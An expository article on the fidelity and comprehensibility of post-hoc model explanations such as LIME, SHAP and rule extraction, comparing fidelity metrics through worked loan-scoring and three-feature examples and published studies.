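# Fidelity and Comprehensibility of Post-Hoc Explanations, and How They Depend on the Feature Space

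## What post-hoc explanations are and what the two measures ask of them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces after training. Large models such as neural networks carry out too many operations for anyone to follow, so researchers have built methods for probing a finished model and describing in simpler terms what its output depended on. They usually judge the resulting explanations by their fidelity and comprehensibility. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can understand the explanation and use it correctly. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) includes both in its definition of an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker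 that is both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to the people.

In credit scoring, European law now requires something close to both fidelity and comprehensibility. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, broke the EU's data protection regulation by failing to give a customer meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such information must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Paragraph 66 of the judgment, which the German data-protection site datenschutz notizen quotes, also requires the information to be concise and intelligible. A lender could fail the first requirement with a clear explanation that has little to do with how the score was produced, and the second with a printout of the model's parameters.

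### A loan model and its features

A model here is a function that takes an input and returns an output. A feature is one of the variables used to describe the input, and the feature space is the full set of these variables. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, annual income in thousands of euros and the number of payments missed in the past year. The model starts from 600 points, adds 2 for each thousand euros of income and subtracts 40 for each missed payment. It subtracts another 60 if the applicant earns less than 40 thousand and has missed at least one payment. The lender approves applicants who score 600 or more. An applicant who earns 30 thousand and has missed two payments scores 600 + 60 − 80 − 60 = 520, so the lender refuses the loan.

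This model makes a good test case because it is small enough for the reader to check each explanation against the formula. Nobody needs a method to explain a model this small, but a real scoring model may have hundreds of features and no formula that fits on a page.

A global explanation describes the model over all inputs, and a local explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's score of 520. The two can differ a good deal. For example, the 60-point deduction matters to this applicant but is irrelevant to anyone who earns more than 40 thousand.

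Explanations also differ in form. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or near one input. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that, for a linear model, a reasonable local attribution is the feature's coefficient times its value. By that rule, the applicant's income contributes 2 × 30 = 60 points, which implicitly compares the applicant with somebody who earns nothing. Any attribution needs some such comparison, and the removal rule is the choice of what replaces a feature when a method "removes" it. In the loan example, the replacement values will come from a reference applicant who earns 50 thousand, has missed no payments and scores 700. The attributions then have to explain the gap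 of 180 points between the two applicants.

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME treats the model as a black box, meaning it needs only to send it inputs and read its outputs.

LIME first rewrites the input in an interpretable representation, a second set of features chosen so that readers can understand them. For a text, this can be a list of ones and zeros showing which words are present, even if the classifier itself uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). For the loan applicant, it can be two switches, one per feature, where 1 means the applicant's own value and 0 means the reference applicant's value.

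LIME then perturbs the input by flipping switches at random, translates each altered copy back into the model's features, and runs the model on it. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original and fits a linear model with few terms to the weighted results. In this example, each replaced feature halves a copy's weight. Two switches allow only four copies, so the whole procedure fits in a table.

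| Income | Missed payments | Model's score | Weight | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (own) | 2 (own) | 520 | 1 | 526.7 |
| 30 (own) | 0 (reference) | 660 | 1/2 | 646.7 |
| 50 (reference) | 2 (own) | 620 | 1/2 | 606.7 |
| 50 (reference) | 0 (reference) | 700 | 1/4 | 726.7 |

The surrogate in the last column is 726.7 − 80 × (income switch) − 120 × (missed-payments switch). The applicant would learn that income lowered the score by about 80 points and missed payments lowered it by about 120.

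In general LIME chooses the explanation

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G}\,\bigl[\,\Omega(g) + \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x)\,\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$, and $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness to the input $x$. For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues use the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

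with $z'$ a setting of the switches, $z$ the same copy in the model's features, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. The penalty $\Omega$ measures complexity. In their experiments it is a hard limit: zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ features and infinite if it uses more.

A small loss $\mathcal{L}$ means high fidelity near the input, and a small $\Omega$ is meant to make the explanation comprehensible. In the loan case, the two-feature surrogate has a loss of 400. With $K = 1$, the best surrogate keeps missed payments and drops income, which raises the loss to 3,600.

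### Shapley values: dividing up the gap

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that divide the difference between an output and a reference output among the features. The rule of division comes from game theory. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on which set $S$ of employees turns up for work. The Shapley value of employee $i$ is a weighted average of the extra profit that $i$ brings to each possible group of colleagues:

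$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the full set of employees, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. To explain a model, we replace employees with features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values.

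Two features can be switched in two orders, each with weight 1/2. If income comes first, switching it from 50 to 30 lowers the score from 700 to 660, a change of −40. If income comes second, after missed payments, the same switch lowers the score from 620 to 520, a change of −100, because the 60-point deduction now applies. Income's Shapley value is the average, −70. For missed payments, the two changes are −80 and −140, so the Shapley value is −110.

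The values add up to −180, the whole gap. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy. They proved that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature must get zero. The second is that a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME's surrogate lacks local accuracy in the loan case because it gives 526.7 for an applicant whose score is 520.

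Lundberg and Lee also showed that Shapley values solve LIME's minimisation problem if one sets the complexity penalty to zero and changes the weights, making them infinite for the copy with every switch on and the copy with every switch off. The surrogate must then pass exactly through 520 and 700, but it fits the two mixed copies less well. It is off by 30 points on each, compared with 13 for LIME, and its loss under LIME's weights is 900, compared with LIME's 400. So an explanation can have exactly the right sum at one input and still fit worse around that input. With the penalty at zero, nothing in the calculation limits the explanation's length either. A model with 300 features gets 300 numbers, and somebody still has to decide which of them to show.

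The explanation also depends on the choice of reference. Chen and colleagues use the term "baseline Shapley values" for values computed from a single reference input, and describe the choice of that input as somewhat arbitrary. Other removal rules average over replacement values drawn from data, either accounting for or ignoring how the features vary together.

### Where the two criteria came from

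Both criteria are older than LIME and SHAP. In the 1990s, researchers working on rule extraction tried to turn trained neural networks into readable if-then rules, and they needed a way to evaluate them. The standard framework came from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, and Zhou (2004) sets out its four criteria in *Rule Extraction*. Fidelity is usually the percentage of test examples on which the rules and the network agree, and accuracy the percentage that the rules classify correctly. Consistency means that rules extracted in different training sessions classify examples the same way. Comprehensibility is measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule.

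Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, use three of these in an algorithm called TREPAN. It imitates a network by building a decision tree, a branching series of yes/no questions about the features. TREPAN has the network label the training examples and as many invented examples as it needs, drawing each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. It extends the tree first where fidelity could increase most, and stops at a size limit, which was 15 questions in their experiments. They tested it on four data sets: heart disease, promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene), protein-coding DNA and votes in the US Congress.

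| Data set | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity to the network | Questions in the tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

This table reports a direct measurement of fidelity but only a proxy for comprehensibility. Craven and Shavlik wrote that comprehensibility was problematic to measure, so they counted the questions and symbols in each tree and took its size as representative of how readable it was.

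Size is only part of what the field had meant by comprehensibility. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), quotes Ryszard Michalski, an early machine learning researcher who postulated in 1983 that the components of a learned description should be "directly interpretable in natural language". This condition applies to the features, so counting the questions in a tree cannot show whether the tree meets it. For example, a tree of ten questions about unlabelled table columns is small but still unreadable.

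The 1990s vocabulary is still in use, largely unchanged. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, adopt comprehensibility, fidelity and accuracy as criteria for explanations in general and note that researchers first framed them for rule extraction. The technique of learning from a network's answers without examining its internals, as TREPAN does, also carried over. Andrews and colleagues called such methods "pedagogical", and Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, count work by Ribeiro and colleagues among the recent examples.

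### Accuracy and plausibility

Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the model, unlike accuracy, which measures how well the model's outputs match the truth. If the refused applicant would have repaid the loan, the score of 520 was a mistake, but a high-fidelity explanation still has to account for that score.

On the promoter task, the tree's accuracy was higher than its fidelity, so it agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was supposed to describe. The task has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 14.3% of the test examples, and the network was 3 points more accurate overall, so the tree was right and the network wrong on between 5% and 6% of the examples. These cases raise the tree's accuracy but lower its fidelity.

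Zhou argues that extracted rules cannot maximise both accuracy and fidelity, because when the network errs on an example, the rules can either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhou therefore recommends ignoring fidelity when the goal is an accurate and readable classifier, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand a particular network, as it is in post-hoc explanation.

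Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it matches the model, and it is easy to mistake for comprehensibility. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) defines the two separately. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. Two of the paper's example rules predict a high quality of living in a city, one if the city has hosted the Summer Olympics, and the other if at least one record was made there and it has at least 22 companies or organisations. Anybody can apply either rule without error, but users rated the Olympic rule highly and the other one poorly.

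Plausibility is an even worse guide to fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because plausible-looking explanations would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection with how the classifier works. They also describe a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with its explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the model may be the worst case.

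An explanation that is faithful to the model but seems unreasonable to a reader can still be valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words that contributed most to the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons for calling a text atheist, but the classifier did rely on them. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A method tuned to give explanations that readers like would have highlighted religious vocabulary and hidden the fault.

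### The supposed trade-off, and what it takes for granted

Researchers usually claim that fidelity and comprehensibility trade off. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes "a central tension between a concise explanation and an accurate one". Craven and Shavlik limited the size of TREPAN's trees because in some domains only a very large tree can describe a network with high fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME's objective under a heading that refers to the trade-off.

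The claim is almost trivially true when the set of features is fixed and comprehensibility is measured by size. Any one-feature surrogate is also a two-feature surrogate with one weight set to zero, so raising the limit on the number of features can't increase the smallest possible loss. In the loan example, that loss fell from 3,600 to 400.

Both conditions are open to doubt. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. And the features need not stay fixed. Suppose LIME gets one new switch in the loan case, "low income together with missed payments", which is on for the applicant and off for the other three copies. The best surrogate that uses only this switch has a loss of 1,120, less than a third of the 3,600 for the best surrogate that uses one original feature. The explanation still has one term, most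 readers would follow it easily, and its fidelity is much higher. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on which features the explanation can use.

Changing the vocabulary can also do harm. Weld and Bansal observe that users who are confused about a model's terms will not understand the model, and that too many features may overwhelm them. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some interpretable representations are too limited to explain certain behaviours. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches can explain why. Jacovi and Goldberg find that the common tests of attributions over a text rely on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently. The loan model's 60-point deduction violates this assumption.

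In practice, scores for fidelity and comprehensibility tend to rest on five assumptions about features:

1. Readers know what each feature means.
2. There is a reliable way to translate the explanation's features into the model's.
3. Equivalent encodings of the same information lead to the same explanation.
4. A method can remove any feature separately and leave the others as they were.
5. A few features, and a neighbourhood of usable size around the input, are enough to explain an output.

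## How fidelity is measured and why its measures disagree

The definition of fidelity leaves a good deal to settle before anyone can compute a number. Somebody has to decide which behaviour to examine and what counts as a match. Researchers have decided this in many ways. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of metrics for evaluating explanations, found them across 362 sources. The scores in common use still fall into a few families, and a model with three features is enough to show how they work and where they part ways. Its score is

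$$s(x) = 0.8\,\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

and the input to explain is $x = (1, 1, 1)$, which scores 1. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are substitutes, because either one adds 0.8 and the other then adds nothing. The removal rule sets a removed feature to 0. In a real model such removals can create off-distribution inputs, whose outputs may mean little. This formula holds for every input, so any disagreement comes from the measures themselves.

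### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

For a surrogate model, the natural measure is how closely its outputs follow the outputs of the model it imitates. Craven and Shavlik counted matching labels, while LIME minimises a weighted squared error between scores. The two can give very different impressions of the same surrogate. Suppose we fit a linear surrogate to all eight on/off settings of the three features, with equal weights. The best fit is

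$$g(x) = 0.2 + 0.4\,x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.2\,x_3$$

The surrogate's score differs from the model's by exactly 0.2 on all eight inputs, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1. But if a score of 0.5 or more means "yes", the two give the same answer every time, so fidelity measured by labels is 100%.

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) uses a looser measure of fidelity. It pairs a classifier with a separate interpreter and counts how often the classifier's predicted class is among the interpreter's top few. On QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, the figure was 94.7% for the top two classes and 98.2% for the top four. This percentage can only rise as more classes are included, so it means little without the number of classes.

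A surrogate can also match the model's outputs without using the same features. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every test record, the surrogate $0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_3$ matches the model perfectly on those records. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use $x_2$.

### Attributions as predictions of change

One can read the numbers in a feature attribution as a prediction of how far the score will fall when features go missing. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the average squared error of that prediction:

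$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. Lower is better.

The attributions (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are Shapley values computed with an all-zero reference input, which split the 0.8 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The attributions (0, 0, 0.2) are how much the score falls when one removes each feature alone. Both are arithmetically correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method relies on assumptions, such as the choice of reference or removal rule.

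If the evaluator removes features one at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.2. The attribution (0, 0, 0.2) predicts these falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley values are off by 0.4 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so their infidelity is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or about 0.107. If the evaluator instead removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, the score falls by 0.8. The Shapley values predict this fall exactly, but (0, 0, 0.2) predicts no fall, so its infidelity is 0.64.

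An evaluator can also mix the two tests, removing the pair with probability $p$ and otherwise a single feature at random. The ranking then flips at $p = 1/7$, and the concept of fidelity doesn't determine whether $p$ should be above or below that value.

Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues in 2020, uses the same ingredients in a different way:

$$\mathrm{FC}(\phi) = \mathrm{Corr}_{S:\,|S| = n}\Bigl(\textstyle\sum_{j \in S} \phi_j,\;\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

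The set $S$ ranges over random groups of $n$ features, and $x^{\setminus S}$ is the input without them. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. Because a correlation doesn't depend on scale, multiplying every attribution by ten leaves this score unchanged, although it would make the infidelity much worse.

In the example, the choice of $n$ determines which attribution scores better. With $n = 1$, the Shapley values score −1, the worst possible score, and (0, 0, 0.2) scores 1. With $n = 2$, the scores are swapped.

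### Deleting features and keeping them

Some explanations only name a subset of features, called a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for rationales in 2020. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when one deletes the rationale $R$, and sufficiency is the fall when one keeps only the rationale:

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

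Higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency. The rationale $\{x_1\}$ has a comprehensiveness of 0, because removing $x_1$ doesn't lower the score while $x_2$ is present, and a sufficiency of 0.2, because $x_1$ alone gives a score of 0.8. The rationale $\{x_3\}$ has a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.8. So $\{x_3\}$ is better by comprehensiveness and $\{x_1\}$ is better by sufficiency. Both results describe the model correctly, since $x_1$ has a larger effect on the score than $x_3$ but can be replaced by $x_2$, while no other feature can replace $x_3$.

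This reversal can happen only when features interact. If the score were a plain sum, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, deleting $R$ would lower it by exactly what the features in $R$ contribute, and keeping only $R$ would lower it by what the others contribute. The two drops would add up to $s(x)$, so a rationale with higher comprehensiveness would also have better sufficiency. The correct weights would also have zero infidelity no matter which features the evaluator removed together. How far these measures agree therefore depends partly on the model, and measures that agree on a nearly additive model may disagree on another.

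The same name can also refer to different measures. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, uses "sufficiency" for the extent to which inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction.

For an attribution, one can delete features in order of importance and track the score. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve:

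$$\mathrm{AOPC}_L(\phi) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

where $S_k$ contains the $k$ features with the highest attributions and $L$ is the number of steps. A high value means that the score fell quickly. An insertion curve works in the opposite direction. It starts from an empty or blurred input, restores the features in order of importance, and rewards a quick recovery. Averaging the score over all steps, including the empty start, gives the insertion figures below. Other variants add random noise to the top features instead of deleting them, and count the absolute change, so that a rise in the score helps the explanation as much as a fall.

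| Measure | Better | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, single removals | Low | 0.107 | 0 |
| Infidelity, $x_1$ and $x_2$ together | Low | 0 | 0.64 |
| Faithfulness correlation, $n = 1$ | High | −1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness correlation, $n = 2$ | High | 1 | −1 |
| Deletion curve, one step | High | 0 | 0.10 |
| Deletion curve, three steps | High | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Insertion curve, three steps | High | 0.65 | 0.55 |

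The two curves agree here if they run to the end, but they don't agree on the best order. The order $x_1, x_3, x_2$ gets 0.70 for insertion, the highest value of any order, and 0.30 for deletion, the lowest. Its insertion value is high because $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is back, so it is better to restore $x_3$ next. Its deletion value is low because the score hardly moves until both substitutes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are gone.

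### Models whose true effects are known

All these scores infer fidelity from a model's responses to altered inputs. Another option is to start with a model whose workings are known and compare the explanation with them. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, built such a test from models that are sums of separate effects:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j$$

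Each effect $f_j$ uses a subset $D_j$ of the features and contributes $C_j$ to the output. These contributions are the correct explanation by construction. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, point out that this is a stronger check than two others also called ground truth. Human annotations of the important features measure plausibility. Artificial data sets in which a good model should rely on certain features do not guarantee that the trained model does.

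An effect may involve several features, but LIME and SHAP give one number per feature. The MatchEffects algorithm therefore links the model's effects to the explainer's features wherever they overlap and compares the sums within each linked group. In the three-feature model, the groups are $\{x_1, x_2\}$, with a true contribution of 0.8, and $\{x_3\}$, with 0.2. The Shapley values match both contributions, while the attribution (0, 0, 0.2) gives the first group 0 instead of 0.8.

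But (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (5, −4.2, 0.2) would also match perfectly, since the test doesn't check how an explanation divides an interaction among features. If all of a model's features interacted, they would form a single group, and any explanation with the right total would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second number for how closely the explainer's features overlap with the true effects. It is 0.75 in the example and shrinks as the interactions grow.

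They generated 2,000 synthetic models with between 2 and 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features, and drew the feature values independently. Besides LIME and SHAP they tested three other explainers:

- PDP (partial dependence plots) averages the model's output over the data while holding a feature fixed.
- MAPLE fits local linear models with the help of a tree ensemble.
- SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates how the features depend on one another.

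The errors of all five methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the size of the interactions. SHAP did best overall. Many runs produced no explanation. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the models and LIME for only 39%. LIME's average error appeared to fall with more features because, among the larger models, it produced explanations only for simple ones.

They also trained additive models on real data about house prices, reoffending, home-equity credit and handwritten digits. They measured error as the cosine distance between the explained and true contributions, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. SHAP's average error was at most 0.003 on the tabular data and 0.049 on the digits. LIME's average error ranged from 0.062 to 0.949.

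SHAP had a mathematical advantage here. For an additive model, the exact Shapley values within each group must sum to the group's contribution minus its average. An exact calculation would therefore score perfectly, and SHAP's remaining errors come from estimating the values. So the results are good evidence that LIME's and MAPLE's numbers are unreliable measures of additive contributions, but weaker evidence that SHAP would suit someone with a different question, such as what happens if a single feature changes.

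Even when a model's true effects are known, evaluators must choose how to compare explanations with them. LIME and MAPLE swapped ranks on the synthetic models when Carmichael and Scheirer switched from cosine distance, which ignores magnitude, to Euclidean distance, which includes it.

The 2023 paper also compared each explainer's error with how well its contributions added up to the model's output. The rank correlation ranged from 0.2 to 1.0 over seven pairings of data and model, and the paper concluded that an explainer can predict the output accurately without being faithful. The direction of the relationship is unclear because the text describes these numbers as correlations with cosine similarity, while a table caption describes them as correlations with cosine distance. Still, the wide range suggests that agreement with the model's output is a poor stand-in for correct attributions.

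Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their 2023 title with a nuanced "no". Bad performance on such simple models is a reason to distrust an explainer on a complicated one, though they acknowledge that good performance proves much less.

### An incomplete definition or a noisy measurement

One could see the disagreement among measures as a sign that most of them are bad. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue instead that it is what one should expect. They write each measure as

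$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\bigl[\,\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\,\bigr]$$

for an explanation $e$. The distribution $\nu$ fixes which altered inputs to compare with $x$, the rule $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the assessments into a single number. They reconstruct eight existing measures in this form, six of which appear here.

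| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes chosen by the evaluator | Squared error of the predicted fall, with a minus sign | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of $n$ features removed | Actual fall paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Fall in the score | None needed |
| Deletion curve | Top features removed step by step | Fall in the score | Mean |
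| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Fall in the score, with a minus sign | None needed |
| Insertion curve | Top features restored step by step | Score reached | Mean |

Each reconstruction ranks explanations in the same order as the original measure. The reconstructions of comprehensiveness and the deletion curve use the same assessment rule and differ only in which inputs they compare.

Shanklin and colleagues think everyone agrees that an explanation should make accurate claims about the model's behaviour, and that measures differ mainly because a rationale or a list of numbers doesn't specify what it claims. For example, offering $\{x_1\}$ as an explanation could mean that the model needed $x_1$, which is false, or that $x_1$ was nearly enough by itself, which is true. They consider this a more important source of disagreement than rival ideas of fidelity or different errors in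 estimating the same quantity. The definition of fidelity is incomplete until somebody decides which claim to assess, and that depends on what the explanation is for. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send after refusing credit, and find that the setting justifies some choices and leaves others open.

The rival view is that the scores all measure one underlying property, but imperfectly. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call them "quality estimators". Because nobody has the true explanation of a neural network to check them against, they argue, one can't establish that an estimator measures the right thing, but one can test whether it behaves reliably. They first make small changes to the input or the model that leave the prediction intact, which should leave the scores and the ranking of explanation methods about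 the same. They also make disruptive changes that alter the predicted class, which should make the scores clearly worse. The average over these tests runs from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a deletion-curve score called Pixel-Flipping got 0.698 and faithfulness correlation got 0.480.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the reversals, because they occur in the three-feature example, where every number is exact. Shanklin and colleagues prove the same point with a four-feature model and three attributions. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first, even though adding a feature never lowers this model's score, and more careful measurement could not make the three measures agree.

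The framework includes only measures that use the model's outputs to evaluate an explanation, which partly explains the finding that all the reconstructed measures share a standard of accuracy. It excludes scores that require retraining the model without certain features. It also excludes tests of whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation, which *Unifying VXAI* lists as a separate family. People who insist on such tests may well have a different idea of fidelity.

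Experiments on real networks show a mixture of causes. In the early and influential *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed reliability tests from psychology. They trained one network to classify small photographs, then applied four attribution methods and an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network, to 10,000 test images. They checked whether each metric ranked the methods in a consistent order from image to image. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means chance, the highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often require to call a measure reliable.

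Different metrics also correlated weakly with each other. For a given attribution method, the correlation across images between the deletion curve and a faithfulness score based on single pixels was between 0.00 and 0.34. Even two versions of the deletion curve, one replacing deleted pixels with random colours and the other with the average colour, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

Deleting the least relevant pixels first gave the oddest result. In this test, a good explanation should make the score fall slowly. The edge detector was among the best, while the two methods that had led when deletion began with the most relevant pixels came third and last. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this partly to large areas of uniform colour. An edge detector marks these areas as unimportant, and painting them with the average colour destroys little information, whatever the network is doing. An explanation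 can therefore do well on this test without any connection to the model, which is a worse problem than noise or an unstated choice. Tomsett and colleagues stress that one network and one task can show only that such failures happen, not how common they are.

Newer comparisons find more agreement between some metrics. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 17 metrics, using four models that read documents through their text, layout and image. Several of the fidelity metrics showed moderate to strong agreement, but Saifullah and colleagues judge two of them unreliable, monotonicity and a version of infidelity with noisy reference values. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, gives infidelity as its example of a faithfulness measure.

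Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in the output, did best overall in DocXEval. Deletion scores work in much the same way, so some of occlusion's lead may come from its resemblance to the test. In the three-feature example, occlusion produces (0, 0, 0.2) when it covers one feature at a time, and this explanation gets a perfect score on any measure that also removes one feature at a time.

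Similar conflicts occur when language models explain their answers in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations of answers in ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. The tests gave opposite results on 48% of the questions, averaged over four models. Because the tests differ in design, the conflict could come from different requirements for what counts as faithful.

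*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) gives a clearer example of a problem with the measuring tools, which better measurement would help fix. Two automatic classifiers were run on the same 10,276 pieces of model reasoning, and one labeled about 83% of them faithful while the other labeled about 70% faithful. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

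Both views are right about some of the evidence. If two scores are meant to measure the same quantity, an evaluator can average them or drop the less reliable one, but if they test different claims, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, the average doesn't correspond to any claim an evaluator would want to make. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes that each metric come with a statement of its assumptions, the evidence for its validity and its relation to other metrics. When metrics disagree, researchers should say which property they prioritize and why.

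### A score that runs backwards

Fidelity metrics differ in whether a higher score is better, even within one study, so this needs checking first. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) uses two fidelity metrics on 32 data sets, and higher is better on one and lower on the other. This causes problems only when people lose track of which is which, as they sometimes do.

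Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited LIME and SHAP on models that classify chronic malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. Their fidelity score replaces the top $k$ features with average values and computes

$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $f$ is the model's output, $F_k$ in the subscript is the set of top features and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The paper's text interprets a value near 1 as a sign that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. The formula does the opposite. If removing the features changes nothing, the fraction is 0 and the score is 1. In the three-feature model, an explanation that names only $x_1$ would get full marks, and one that names $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose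 joint removal costs 0.8, would get 0.2.

The published results suggest that the scores were calculated with the formula as printed, although it could be a misprint. For a neural network explained with LIME, the score is 0.984 after removing three features and 0.734 after removing 82 of the 83. Under the formula, these scores mean that the output shifts by 1.6% and 26.6%, and removing more features should shift it more. The paper's interpretation would instead imply that removing three features disturbs the network more than removing almost all of them. None of the twelve combinations of model and explainer scores higher with more features removed than with three.

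The mistake changes the conclusions. Ralinirina and colleagues take the 0.984 to mean that LIME's top three features are important to the network. SHAP's top three scored 0.839, so removing them shifted the output by 16.1%, about ten times as much as removing LIME's. The error also affects their Trust Score, which averages fidelity with stability under small changes to the input. They report 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP on this network. Using the size of the shift as the measure of fidelity gives LIME about 0.43 and SHAP about 0.47, which reverses the ranking.

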